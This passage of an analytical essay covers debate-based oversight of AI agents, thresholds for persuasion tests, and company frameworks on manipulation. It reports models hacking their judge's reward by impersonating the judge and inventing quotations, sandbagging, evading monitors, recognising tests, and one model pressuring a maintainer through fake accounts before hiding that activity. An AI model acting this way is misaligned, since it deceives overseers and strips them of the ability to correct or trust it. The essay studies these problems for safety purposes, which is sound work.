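This is more troubling for an owner than a persuasively written pull request, because the code itself looked right. The programs contained no appeal to urgency or list of 37 claims for the owner to resist, so a persuasion test based on conversation would have missed the problem.

It is unclear how far the result carries over to the models of 2026. Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and their programming reward was a crude stand-in for human approval that a serious developer would improve on. They also found that models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when the models were wrong. This is only a partial remedy, because it works for programs with good tests but not for most questions on which an overseer needs help.

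In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a debate opponent, the model learned to exploit the judge. It used an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed and added comments that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its answers contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

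The researchers then added a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, and it didn't collapse afterwards. Avoiding the collapse matters more than the modest gain at the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

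The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limiting it to 150 words or fewer solved that, much as a cap on length had removed the AI's lead over champion debaters. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations, claimed errors that weren't there, and easily swayed the judge. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to manipulation of the judge by default unless designers restrict the players. However, some real errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a short limit can prevent the critic from explaining them fully.

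### Flaws that neither side can find

In all these experiments an honest critic could, in principle, find the mistake. With some other arguments, the critic can't. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a number several hundred digits long is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and asserts that each range contains none. Quick tests can show that the number isn't prime, but they don't find its factors, so the critic can't tell which assertions are false.

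At least one of the thousand assertions must be false. The honest debater knows this but can't say which one without factoring the number, which may take an impractical amount of computation. If only one assertion is false, a guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, so the honest debater will almost certainly attack a true statement and lose. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. An agent's case for a large change to a banking system, built from hundreds of plausible claims about separate parts of the code, could have the same structure.

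*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to fix this by changing the second debater's role. The first debater, the prover, still breaks the problem into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, now gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to pick the false one. To gain anything, the prover has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong, and the debate continues from there.

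In the example, the estimator knows that about one range in a thousand contains a factor, so it gives every assertion a probability of 99.9%. Those probabilities imply about one false assertion, which is enough to reject the claim that the number is prime. The prover could object only by pointing to a range where 99.9% is badly wrong, and it doesn't know of one, so the honest side no longer loses for failing to locate the flaw.

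The guarantee assumes that the prover lacks the computing power to tell the estimator's probabilities from better ones, so a much stronger prover could still win. It also assumes that the conclusion is stable, meaning that it doesn't depend on very small changes in the probabilities. The argument about prime numbers fails that condition, since one bad range in a thousand overturns it. Proving that a number is prime would probably need another kind of argument. Much of software security looks similarly fragile, because one overlooked input can make a program insecure even if a thousand other checks are correct.

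Even a stable argument may be too difficult for the person judging it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that people may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are too complex for them to reason about. It proposes that models work through their disagreement together, as people do in mediation, on the theory that the truth is the easiest thing to agree on. This removes the reward for beating an opponent, but two models with the same bad goal might find it easier to agree on something other than the truth.

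### Length, jargon and who speaks first

Debaters can exploit weaknesses in how people judge arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models debate who was guilty in short detective stories, with one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, add jargon, add logical fallacies, or place information where it might anchor the judge's view. Across 369 human judges, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

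The 8.6 points is an average. The estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, and none of them was clearly different from zero. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so they tested techniques that already seemed promising. A model that practised on AI judges before addressing a human could select its arguments in the same way.

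On the other hand, the experiment gave debate little chance to work. The researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the added padding or fallacies. A live opponent might have pointed them out, and that would probably have mattered. The 30% of judges who correctly identified which side was using a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

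Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this large gap, because there were only four stories, each with a fixed order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two of them, and those two mysteries may have been easier to solve than the others.

Judges who wrote about physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who wrote about things like motive. Perhaps better judges look at physical evidence anyway, and telling the others to do so wouldn't help. Still, it would be easy to test a review form on which reviewers record what was observed before they judge whether the agent's explanation makes sense.

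### When the agent outgrows its overseer

Most debate experiments match two equally capable models, whereas an agent may be much more capable than whatever is checking it. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treats oversight as a game between unequal players. On the Elo scale, if A is the agent's rating in a particular game and O is the overseer's,

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

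Equal players each win half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time, and one 800 points behind wins about 1% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at the game itself, which doesn't track general ability exactly. In the paper's model, small improvements in general ability don't raise a weak system's rating, because it can't play the game at all. In a middle range, the rating rises steadily with general ability, and beyond that the game is too easy for extra ability to matter. So the same gap in general ability can decide the outcome in one kind of oversight and barely affect it in another.

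Engels also considers nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of an even stronger one. The table gives the estimated chance of success across a gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code, in which the overseer looks for a planted flaw | 10.0% |
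| Wargames | 9.4% |

All four rates fall further for stronger systems. The backdoor game is the closest to code review, so its 10% rate is discouraging. But the estimates come from curves fitted to contests between AI models, so they don't cover a human programmer with a good set of tests. Also, unlike most coding agents, the agent in the game is trying to plant a flaw.

The formula also shows how an ordinary upgrade could break a working check. Suppose that being right is worth 100 points on one kind of code question, so an honest critic that is otherwise equal to the agent wins 64% of the time. If the owner then replaces the agent with a model that is 200 points more persuasive but keeps the old critic, the critic is 100 points behind overall and wins only 36% of the time. Upgrading the critic by the same amount would restore the 64%.

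### What human judges do with current models

Khan and colleagues found the 88% accuracy in debates by GPT-4-Turbo, now an old model. The debates were about stories, and judges could trust the quotations. Later studies tested factual disputes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 from the models' arguments, without access to the scientific articles behind them.

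*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent test, with 507 people and Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater on both sides. The debates covered scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers had about half the judges start with a false general belief about the subject.

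Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). These results support debate, but less strongly than the 16-point gain alone would. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only nine points ahead. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. Judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after hearing a strong model make the best case for the truth.

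Combining several judges' verdicts did better. The researchers later pooled verdicts that judges had given individually, with more weight for confident judges, and the pooled verdicts were 45.8% accurate before a debate and 65.3% accurate after it. Having judges discuss the debate together added nothing, so an owner who wants a second reviewer on risky merges should probably collect both verdicts before the reviewers talk.

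With AI judges, the results depended on the model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to drop from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so a debate between much stronger models left it no better than random guessing. It looks like a bad idea to replace a human reviewer with a cheap model and rely on debate to make up the difference.

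Most overseers today hear from a single agent, though, and the newest evidence on that case is worse. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared models arguing for true and false answers. False arguments were as persuasive as true ones when people weren't confident to begin with, but relatively less persuasive when people were already confident of the right answer. Arguing for the truth also gave models a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders, and the paper suggests that this advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive. An agent with no opponent is therefore probably riskier the more persuasive it is. The result also strengthens the case for showing reviewers the test results before they hear the agent's argument.

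A reviewer's confidence is only a partial defence against being misled, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. An agent's persuasive skill is useful when a reviewer is sure of a mistaken view and needs to be corrected. Debate is an attempt to keep that benefit while making it harder for the agent to mislead the reviewer.

If an agent's autonomy depends on its persuasive skill, that skill has to be measured against a given overseer and procedure. A hurried programmer who reads a coding agent's summary might be harder to mislead if also given a critique with a failing input to run, while a small model that approves the same agent's merges might be easier to mislead. An owner would have to measure how often each arrangement lets a faulty change through, and measure it again after replacing the agent, the critic or the judge.

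## Turning test results into a threshold

Suppose the owner of a coding agent runs such a test, and the agent persuades a reviewer to approve its faulty changes in three of 1,000 attempts. The owner still has to decide whether three is too many. The threshold could be a fixed score on a standard test, the level of skilled human persuaders, or a maximum success rate against the people who will oversee the agent.

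### Fixed scores and human parity

A fixed score is the easiest of these to use, because a developer can run the same test on every new model. In one Anthropic test, a model runs a simulated social media campaign for several weeks, for example to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. The model has to open accounts, post, and recover when the platforms ban it. It can score up to 32 points on a rubric, and Anthropic associates a range of scores with Tier 2, its higher threshold for harmful manipulation.

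Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 in the two scenarios, up from 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. Those scores put it in the Tier 2 range, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish between models near the threshold. Claude also played the campaign's targets, so the test couldn't show whether a real person would trust the model or whether a changed belief would last.

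Both problems are likely to recur with any fixed score. Models improve until they reach the top of the scale, and points on a rubric have no known relation to q, the chance that an overseer gives in to a bad request. An owner can't tell from a score of 29.5 out of 32 whether a code reviewer would approve one faulty change in ten or one in ten thousand.

Human parity looks like a more meaningful threshold, since companies already employ persuasive people and have some idea how to supervise them, but it would restrict every leading model. Frontier models already beat champion debaters in short text conversations, so a parity threshold wouldn't help an owner choose between a model that beats the experts by four points and one that beats them by twelve.

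Raising the threshold to, say, twice the effect of the best human would help for a while, but human ability isn't a good guide to what is safe in an agent. A con artist who fools one reviewer in 200 is a minor threat to most companies, because somebody will probably report them long before the 200th attempt. An agent might make 200 requests in a week as part of its normal work.

### Success against the actual overseers

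The remaining option is to limit q itself. This kind of threshold is necessary for the inability argument from Dassanayake and colleagues, which is that a model would fail to manipulate people even if it tried.

In its direct form, testers have the model try to manipulate people in situations close to its real job, and show that it almost always fails. The paper's example standard is 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. The tasks have to cover a wide range of realistic settings and people, and the testers need good reason to believe the model performed as well as it could. According to Dassanayake and colleagues, when the paper appeared in July 2025, nobody had yet tested whether a model could manipulate people in pursuit of a misaligned goal, such as disabling oversight.

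Another, indirect form of the argument is that the model lacks an ability that manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues list three: knowing its own situation, planning over many steps, and working out what other people believe and want. They consider this argument weaker because the list may be incomplete and because strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A model that understands people but plans badly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation. The indirect argument has also become less convincing. Mythos 5 set up fake accounts to pressure a maintainer and then edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which is hard to do without at least some of each ability.

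### How many trials it takes

Let p be the agent's true success rate on a task. If trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that p is below 0.1%, the owner needs enough trials that a model with a rate of 0.1% would get through them all without a success at most 1% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603

That means 4,603 trials of each task with no successes, or about 92,000 trials for a suite of 20 tasks. If the agent succeeds once on a task, the owner needs about 6,600 trials of that task to reach the same confidence.

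A rate of 0.1% also offers less protection than it seems to. Over 1,000 independent bad requests, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a rate of about 0.001% per request, and showing with 99% confidence that the rate is that low takes roughly 458,000 trials with no successes.

| Success rate per request | Trials without a success needed for 99% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 bad requests |
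| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 459 | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | 9.5% |
| 0.001005% | About 458,000 | 1% |

If each trial takes a programmer 15 minutes and costs $25, 4,603 trials cost about $115,000 and 458,000 cost more than $11 million. Few owners would pay that for a single task, and they would have to pay again for the next model.

Reducing the number of bad requests is usually much easier. The calculation assumes that the agent makes 1,000 of them. If the owner could be sure that it would make no more than ten, a success rate of 0.1% per request would keep the chance that any of them succeeds at about 1%, and 4,603 trials would be enough. The owner could ensure this by suspending the agent after a few suspicious requests. They could also rely on evidence that the agent rarely makes bad requests, but that evidence comes from deception tests, which have problems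 of their own.

No realistic number of trials could show that the risk of the worst outcomes is low enough. Dassanayake and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts at most a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model copies its own weights (the files that contain the trained model) to an outside computer. If the model made 1,000 manipulative requests a year and any of them could lead to this, q would have to be about one in a billion, and showing that would take about 4.6 billion trials. The company would have to rely mostly on other protections, such as making sure that nobody who talks to the model can release the files.

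### When trials are not independent

All of these figures assume that the trials are independent, as if a new reviewer saw a new request every time. In practice, some reviewers are easier to persuade than others, and an owner will want to use each reviewer more than once.

Suppose 1% of reviewers give in to a tenth of bad requests, and the other 99% never give in. The average rate is still 0.1%. The owner tests the agent on 100 reviewers with 46 requests each, for 4,600 trials in total. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 is susceptible, in which case the agent can't succeed however many requests it makes. So an agent right at the limit passes about 37% of the time, not the 1% given by the formula for independent trials. To lower that to 1%, the owner needs about 460 reviewers, since adding more requests per reviewer barely helps.

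The same pattern changes the risk once the agent is at work. An owner with one reviewer, picked at random, now has about a 1% chance of any bad approval in 1,000 bad requests, compared with 63% before. But in that 1% of cases, the reviewer approves about 100 of the requests. An owner who could survive one bad merge but not a hundred is therefore worse off, even though the expected number of bad approvals is one either way.

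An agent that can choose whom to ask is even more dangerous. If it finds the susceptible reviewers, its success rate rises from 0.1% to 10%. It might also learn from each refusal, so a test with one request per reviewer would understate what it could achieve over a month. Dassanayake and colleagues ask that tests of safeguards against manipulation include evidence that the test subjects are at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible employee. This condition is hard to meet, but it addresses the problem better than testing more average volunteers would.

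### Weak elicitation and ethical limits

A model can also score low because the test didn't bring out its full ability. Developers train models to refuse manipulative tasks, so a released model may fail by declining. Anthropic therefore ran its influence campaign test on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which left out much of that training. That version scored 29.5 out of 32. The fully trained version refused both scenarios, so testing it alone would have recorded a failure.

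The refusals are evidence about the model's willingness to manipulate its reviewer, but they reveal little about how well it could do so. To measure that ability, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest using a version trained only to follow instructions, training the model further to bring out manipulation, or finding prompts that get past its refusals. An owner who rents a model from its developer can usually do only the last.

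Even when a model cooperates, its test results depend on how much effort the testers make. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that performance varies a great deal with a model's prompts, tools and time, and with the expertise of the person using it. If a persuasion test uses one hastily written prompt, the result reflects the quality of that prompt as well as the model's ability.

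There are also things testers shouldn't do to people. Dassanayake and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may be unable to test blackmail, bribery or coercion on human participants, and would probably have to use another AI system as the target. Any of these could get a request approved, so tests on people would miss some of the most worrying methods. Testing those methods on a model instead wouldn't measure how people respond to them. CSIS makes a similar point about dangerous capabilities in general. It argues that safe tests can't fully reproduce a real crisis, and that testers shouldn't try to reproduce one after recent failures to contain models during testing.

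Simulated people are also less reliable test subjects when they are played by a model from the same family as the one being tested. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic's evaluators were largely Claude models, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. The objection applies at least as strongly when Claude plays both the manipulator and its targets, since both might be wrong in the same way about what convinces humans.

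### Models that hide their ability

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming in a test. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes two forms. A model might hide a dangerous ability to avoid restrictions on its use, or it might hold back on work that safety depends on, such as a security review. Both could affect an autonomy gate, since the agent might hide its persuasive skill, and an AI critic that checks the agent's code might conceal the flaws that are hardest to find.

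A gate based on persuasion gives an agent that seeks more freedom a reason to sandbag, because a higher score can only reduce its permissions. The agent does best by appearing unpersuasive, whereas on most tests of skill a model gains by doing well.

A model that sandbags a persuasion test, by deliberately scoring below its ability, deceives the people who decide what it may do. Dassanayake and colleagues make this point about manipulation tests generally. This deception takes little persuasive skill, because writing a dull argument is easy. A very low score could therefore come from a model that can't influence people or from one that has just influenced its overseers by misleading them about its abilities.

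There is little evidence that current models sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, on their own. Anthropic had another model read 500 transcripts of Mythos 5.1 in chemical and biological tests and 300 in cybersecurity tests, and the reviewing model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This is mildly reassuring, but the audit didn't cover the manipulation test.

It is more doubtful that such an audit would catch a model that was trying to hide its abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests without being detected, even by monitors that look specifically for sandbagging. OpenAI adds that a monitor with access only to a model's actions can hardly distinguish deliberate failure from inability. Reading the model's reasoning normally helps, but Astra has more control over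 what it writes there than its predecessor did.

Researchers have tried several ways of detecting sandbagging, most of which suit persuasion tests badly:

- Scores below chance. Psychologists catch people who fake memory loss by giving them questions with two possible answers. Someone who really can't remember gets about half right, so someone who gets far fewer must know the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured answers in particular positions instead of avoiding the right ones, so this sign can fail. A persuasive conversation also has no right answer to avoid.
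- Added noise. Testers make small random changes to the model's weights. An honest model gets gradually worse, while a sandbagging one often improves at first, because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the ability. This requires the weights, and a new group of human subjects for every level of noise.
- Varied settings. Testers change the signs that anyone is watching and look for sudden improvements. An owner can do this without access to the weights.
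- Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), their results vary between models, and they often fail on kinds of deception other than the ones they were built to find.

Much of this research uses "password-locked" models, which researchers train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. These models are convenient because the researchers know what ability is hidden. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might do it differently.

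### Models that recognise a test

A model can hide an ability in tests and still use it in real use only if it can tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models do this. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model a few questions about every transcript, such as whether the user seemed to have a real problem to solve.

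They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

These scores show what models can do when someone asks them directly. Li and colleagues did not measure whether a model thinks about the question unprompted or acts on the answer. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly, since a model could sandbag this test too. Questions that worked well on one model could be close to useless on another, so a low score may only mean that the testers asked the wrong questions.

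Some models mention, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI over three days, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. When Astra reasoned for as long as it could, the figure rose to 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that another outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment for this reason.

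A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In one scenario, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, pointing the user towards friends and a therapist, but the tool's translations described the conversation as a scoring exercise, even though nobody had mentioned grading. This is discouraging because researchers would need this sort of scenario to test whether a model exploits a long relationship.

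Developers have tried to correct for test awareness in two main ways. One is to make the test more like real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier agents, kept the conversations up to the last step, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce that step with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, far below Apollo's figures. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of Astra's runs and 0.135% of Sol's, so Astra's rate was 53% lower. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had shown awareness, Astra's rate was about 57% lower. Stated awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain Astra's better behaviour, although unstated awareness still might.

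This method works less well for persuasion. A computer can simulate the result of a command, but no record shows how a reviewer would have responded to an argument that the old agent never made.

The other correction is to suppress the model's awareness of being tested by changing its internal activity during the test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic has also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 often recognises tests, with only modest effects on its behaviour. So the distortion looks real but fairly small in the models Anthropic has checked so far.

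Test awareness probably distorts estimates of a, the chance that an agent makes a bad request, more than estimates of q, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would at work. In a test of q, the testers openly tell the model to persuade someone, so this awareness changes the result only if the model also deliberately underperforms. Li and colleagues recommend that testers publish a measure of awareness alongside every result, which would at least let an owner see which low scores to distrust.

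### False alarms and missed dangers

Strict thresholds fail some safe agents as well as unsafe ones. If the test requires no successes in 4,603 trials, an agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once and so failing the test. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent would need a true rate of about 0.002%. Running more trials reduces this problem. With 20,000 trials, the owner could allow up to nine successes and keep the same confidence, and the agent at half the limit would fail only 54% of the time.

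How many false alarms to accept depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let r be the chance that the agent is too persuasive for its reviewers, L the expected loss from granting a permission if it is, and B the benefit of granting it if it isn't. The owner should withhold the permission when

r × L > (1 − r) × B, which is the same as r > B / (B + L)

Suppose an agent could be allowed to change a live payment system with one reviewer's approval. This would save $10,000 a month, but if the agent is too persuasive, the expected loss is $490,000. The owner should withhold permission if there is more than a 2% chance that the agent is too persuasive. For an internal tool with the same savings but an expected loss of $2,500, the threshold is 80%. A single threshold for both would be too high for the payment system, too low for the internal tool, or both.

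The formula can also help us decide how to treat an inconclusive result such as Anthropic's. Such a result leaves the default in place, so the outcome depends on whether the rule withholds a permission until tests show that the agent can't persuade its reviewers, or grants it until tests show danger. The inability argument requires proof of safety, which makes sense when L is much larger than B. For a practice project that nobody depends on, it would be reasonable to require proof of danger before withholding the permission.

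### Safety margins and retesting

A safety margin puts the threshold below the level the owner considers dangerous, to allow for ability the test missed and for improvement before the next test. Dassanayake and colleagues recommend such a margin for the indirect argument, because new tools, further training or better software around a model can make it more capable after release. Google's alert thresholds, which a model is expected to reach before it becomes dangerous, serve a similar purpose.

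Adding a margin requires many more trials when the limit is already low. Suppose the owner thinks that better elicitation might have doubled the agent's success rate, and that new tools might triple it before the next test. To keep the true rate under 0.1%, the agent's measured rate has to be below a sixth of that, which takes about 27,600 trials to show instead of 4,603. A margin also causes more false alarms. Anthropic accepted this when it gave the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5.1 a wider margin because the model was more capable, knowing that they would block some harmless requests.

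Testing more often allows a smaller margin. CSIS recommends that government agencies require recurring tests of the models they buy, and a reassessment whenever a model's performance changes materially. For a persuasion threshold, a new model, a new team of reviewers and a change in how the agent presents its work are equally good reasons to retest. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that manipulative ability could appear abruptly in a larger model, so a good result for the previous model offers little reassurance about a larger one.

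Retesting can also let a dangerous agent pass by luck. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% has a 1% chance of passing the 4,603-trial test. If its developer makes small changes and retests it after each failure, it has a nearly 10% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An owner should therefore count the earlier failures as evidence too, unless the developer can show that the changes made the agent less persuasive.

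## What company frameworks and laws do about persuasion now

The owner of a coding agent might prefer to adopt an existing threshold rather than invent one. Several AI developers have set thresholds for persuasion or manipulation, and European law deals with manipulation in two places. Nearly all of these rules concern influence on the public, for example in an election, and few cover an agent's influence on the person who reviews its work.

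### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of four risks it would track under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. The other three were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI graded each risk from low to critical, and for persuasion it compared the model's output with what human persuaders achieve.

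| Level | How persuasive the model is | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Like typical human-written content, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | The model would act as a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | The model could dramatically affect elections |
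| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | The model could be a weapon for controlling states or extracting secrets |

OpenAI worried mainly that AI could make strong persuasion cheap. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, but a model can produce any amount of persuasion, up to its own level of skill, at almost no cost.

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower on every risk with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. OpenAI therefore would not have released a model that still scored high for persuasion. It had no separate rule for releasing such a model with fewer permissions, although it could perhaps have counted restricted permissions as a safeguard that lowered the score.

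The autonomy category also covered a model's abilities, such as making money and copying itself without help, rather than what OpenAI allowed it to do. A high persuasion score did not affect the autonomy rating.

Under OpenAI's rule, a model could be released only if it was rated medium or lower for persuasion. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model's text just above the threshold for medium and its voice as low. The text was no more persuasive than human writing overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons.

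The models of 2026 are hard to place on this scale. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, they moved opinions much further than random survey workers did, so they are clearly past medium. But the high level describes someone who can change a whole country, and Tadepalli found almost no sign of AI persuasion in the American midterms. A model that beats a champion debater in a 14-minute conversation is somewhere between the two levels. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI's choice between medium and high would have decided whether it could release the model.

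### Why OpenAI removed the category

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk has to meet five criteria:

- Plausible: there is a believable path from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can follow the ability that creates the risk.
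- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: people couldn't already cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly stop it once it starts.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit its criteria, and that many of the problems need solutions at a "systemic or societal level". It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

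Fortune (2025) reported that several experts praised the new framework's clearer categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others were concerned. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found the case for dropping persuasion unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argued that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from doing so too. He pointed to OpenAI's own former critical level, which described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their interests.

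OpenAI's explanation is fairly convincing for elections. Changing a country's opinions takes time, other people can argue back, and it is hard to measure how much of the change a model caused. The explanation is much less convincing for the people who oversee a model. If a model persuades an employee to release its weights, the harm could be immediate and irreversible. Whether persuasion meets the last criterion therefore depends on whom the model persuades and what that person controls.

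Mowshowitz's objection is also strongest in that case. A model that could convince almost anyone could presumably convince the people at OpenAI who decide whether it is safe. The persuasion experiments don't suggest that any current model is close to that level, but a company sets a threshold so that it has a plan before a model gets there.

The change also affected tests more directly relevant to oversight. In 2023, OpenAI counted deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) as part of persuasion. The 2025 framework moved related abilities into "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but doesn't track in the same way. One of these, long-range autonomy, includes social engineering when a model needs it to complete an attack. Another, undermining safeguards, includes deceiving overseers and colluding with monitoring models.

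These abilities can still matter if the model is also dangerous in one of the tracked categories. OpenAI then has to explain how it would stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, and the explanation must hold even given any ability to undermine safeguards that its tests have found. The framework isn't entirely consistent about when this applies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review by AI Lab Watch, says it probably requires safeguards against misalignment only when a model with high cyber ability is used at large scale inside the company.

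OpenAI lists five arguments that such an explanation could use: the model can't cause the harm because of "restricted permissions", it can't carry out the task alone, it has good values, it follows instructions reliably, or people or other models would catch it. OpenAI therefore recognises restricted permissions as a safeguard, but a high persuasion score alone doesn't require the company to use them.

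This makes some sense. In the risk formula a × q × H, persuasive skill matters little if the harm H is small, and a model that can build weapons or break into computers can do a lot of harm. But an agent with neither ability can still do serious damage if its owner has given it access to a bank's payment system. The developer can't know about that access when it tests the model, so it is largely up to the owner to take H into account.

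### OpenAI's rules in 2026

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. When it published this document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. The framework sets three tiers of ability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, so no persuasion score automatically triggers a response. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

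Monitoring makes sense for influence operations because they involve many accounts and messages, which gives OpenAI a chance to spot the pattern and ban the people responsible. Monitoring works less well when one reviewer approves a disastrous merge, because the harm may be done before anyone sees a pattern.

Loss of control is more relevant to overseers. OpenAI bases its tiers for this risk on how independently a model can work, how well it can deceive, and whether it might take unauthorised actions. At Tier 1, a model behaves deceptively only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to. At Tier 2, it handles long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert, and reliably evades many kinds of detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably establish whether it is evading human control.

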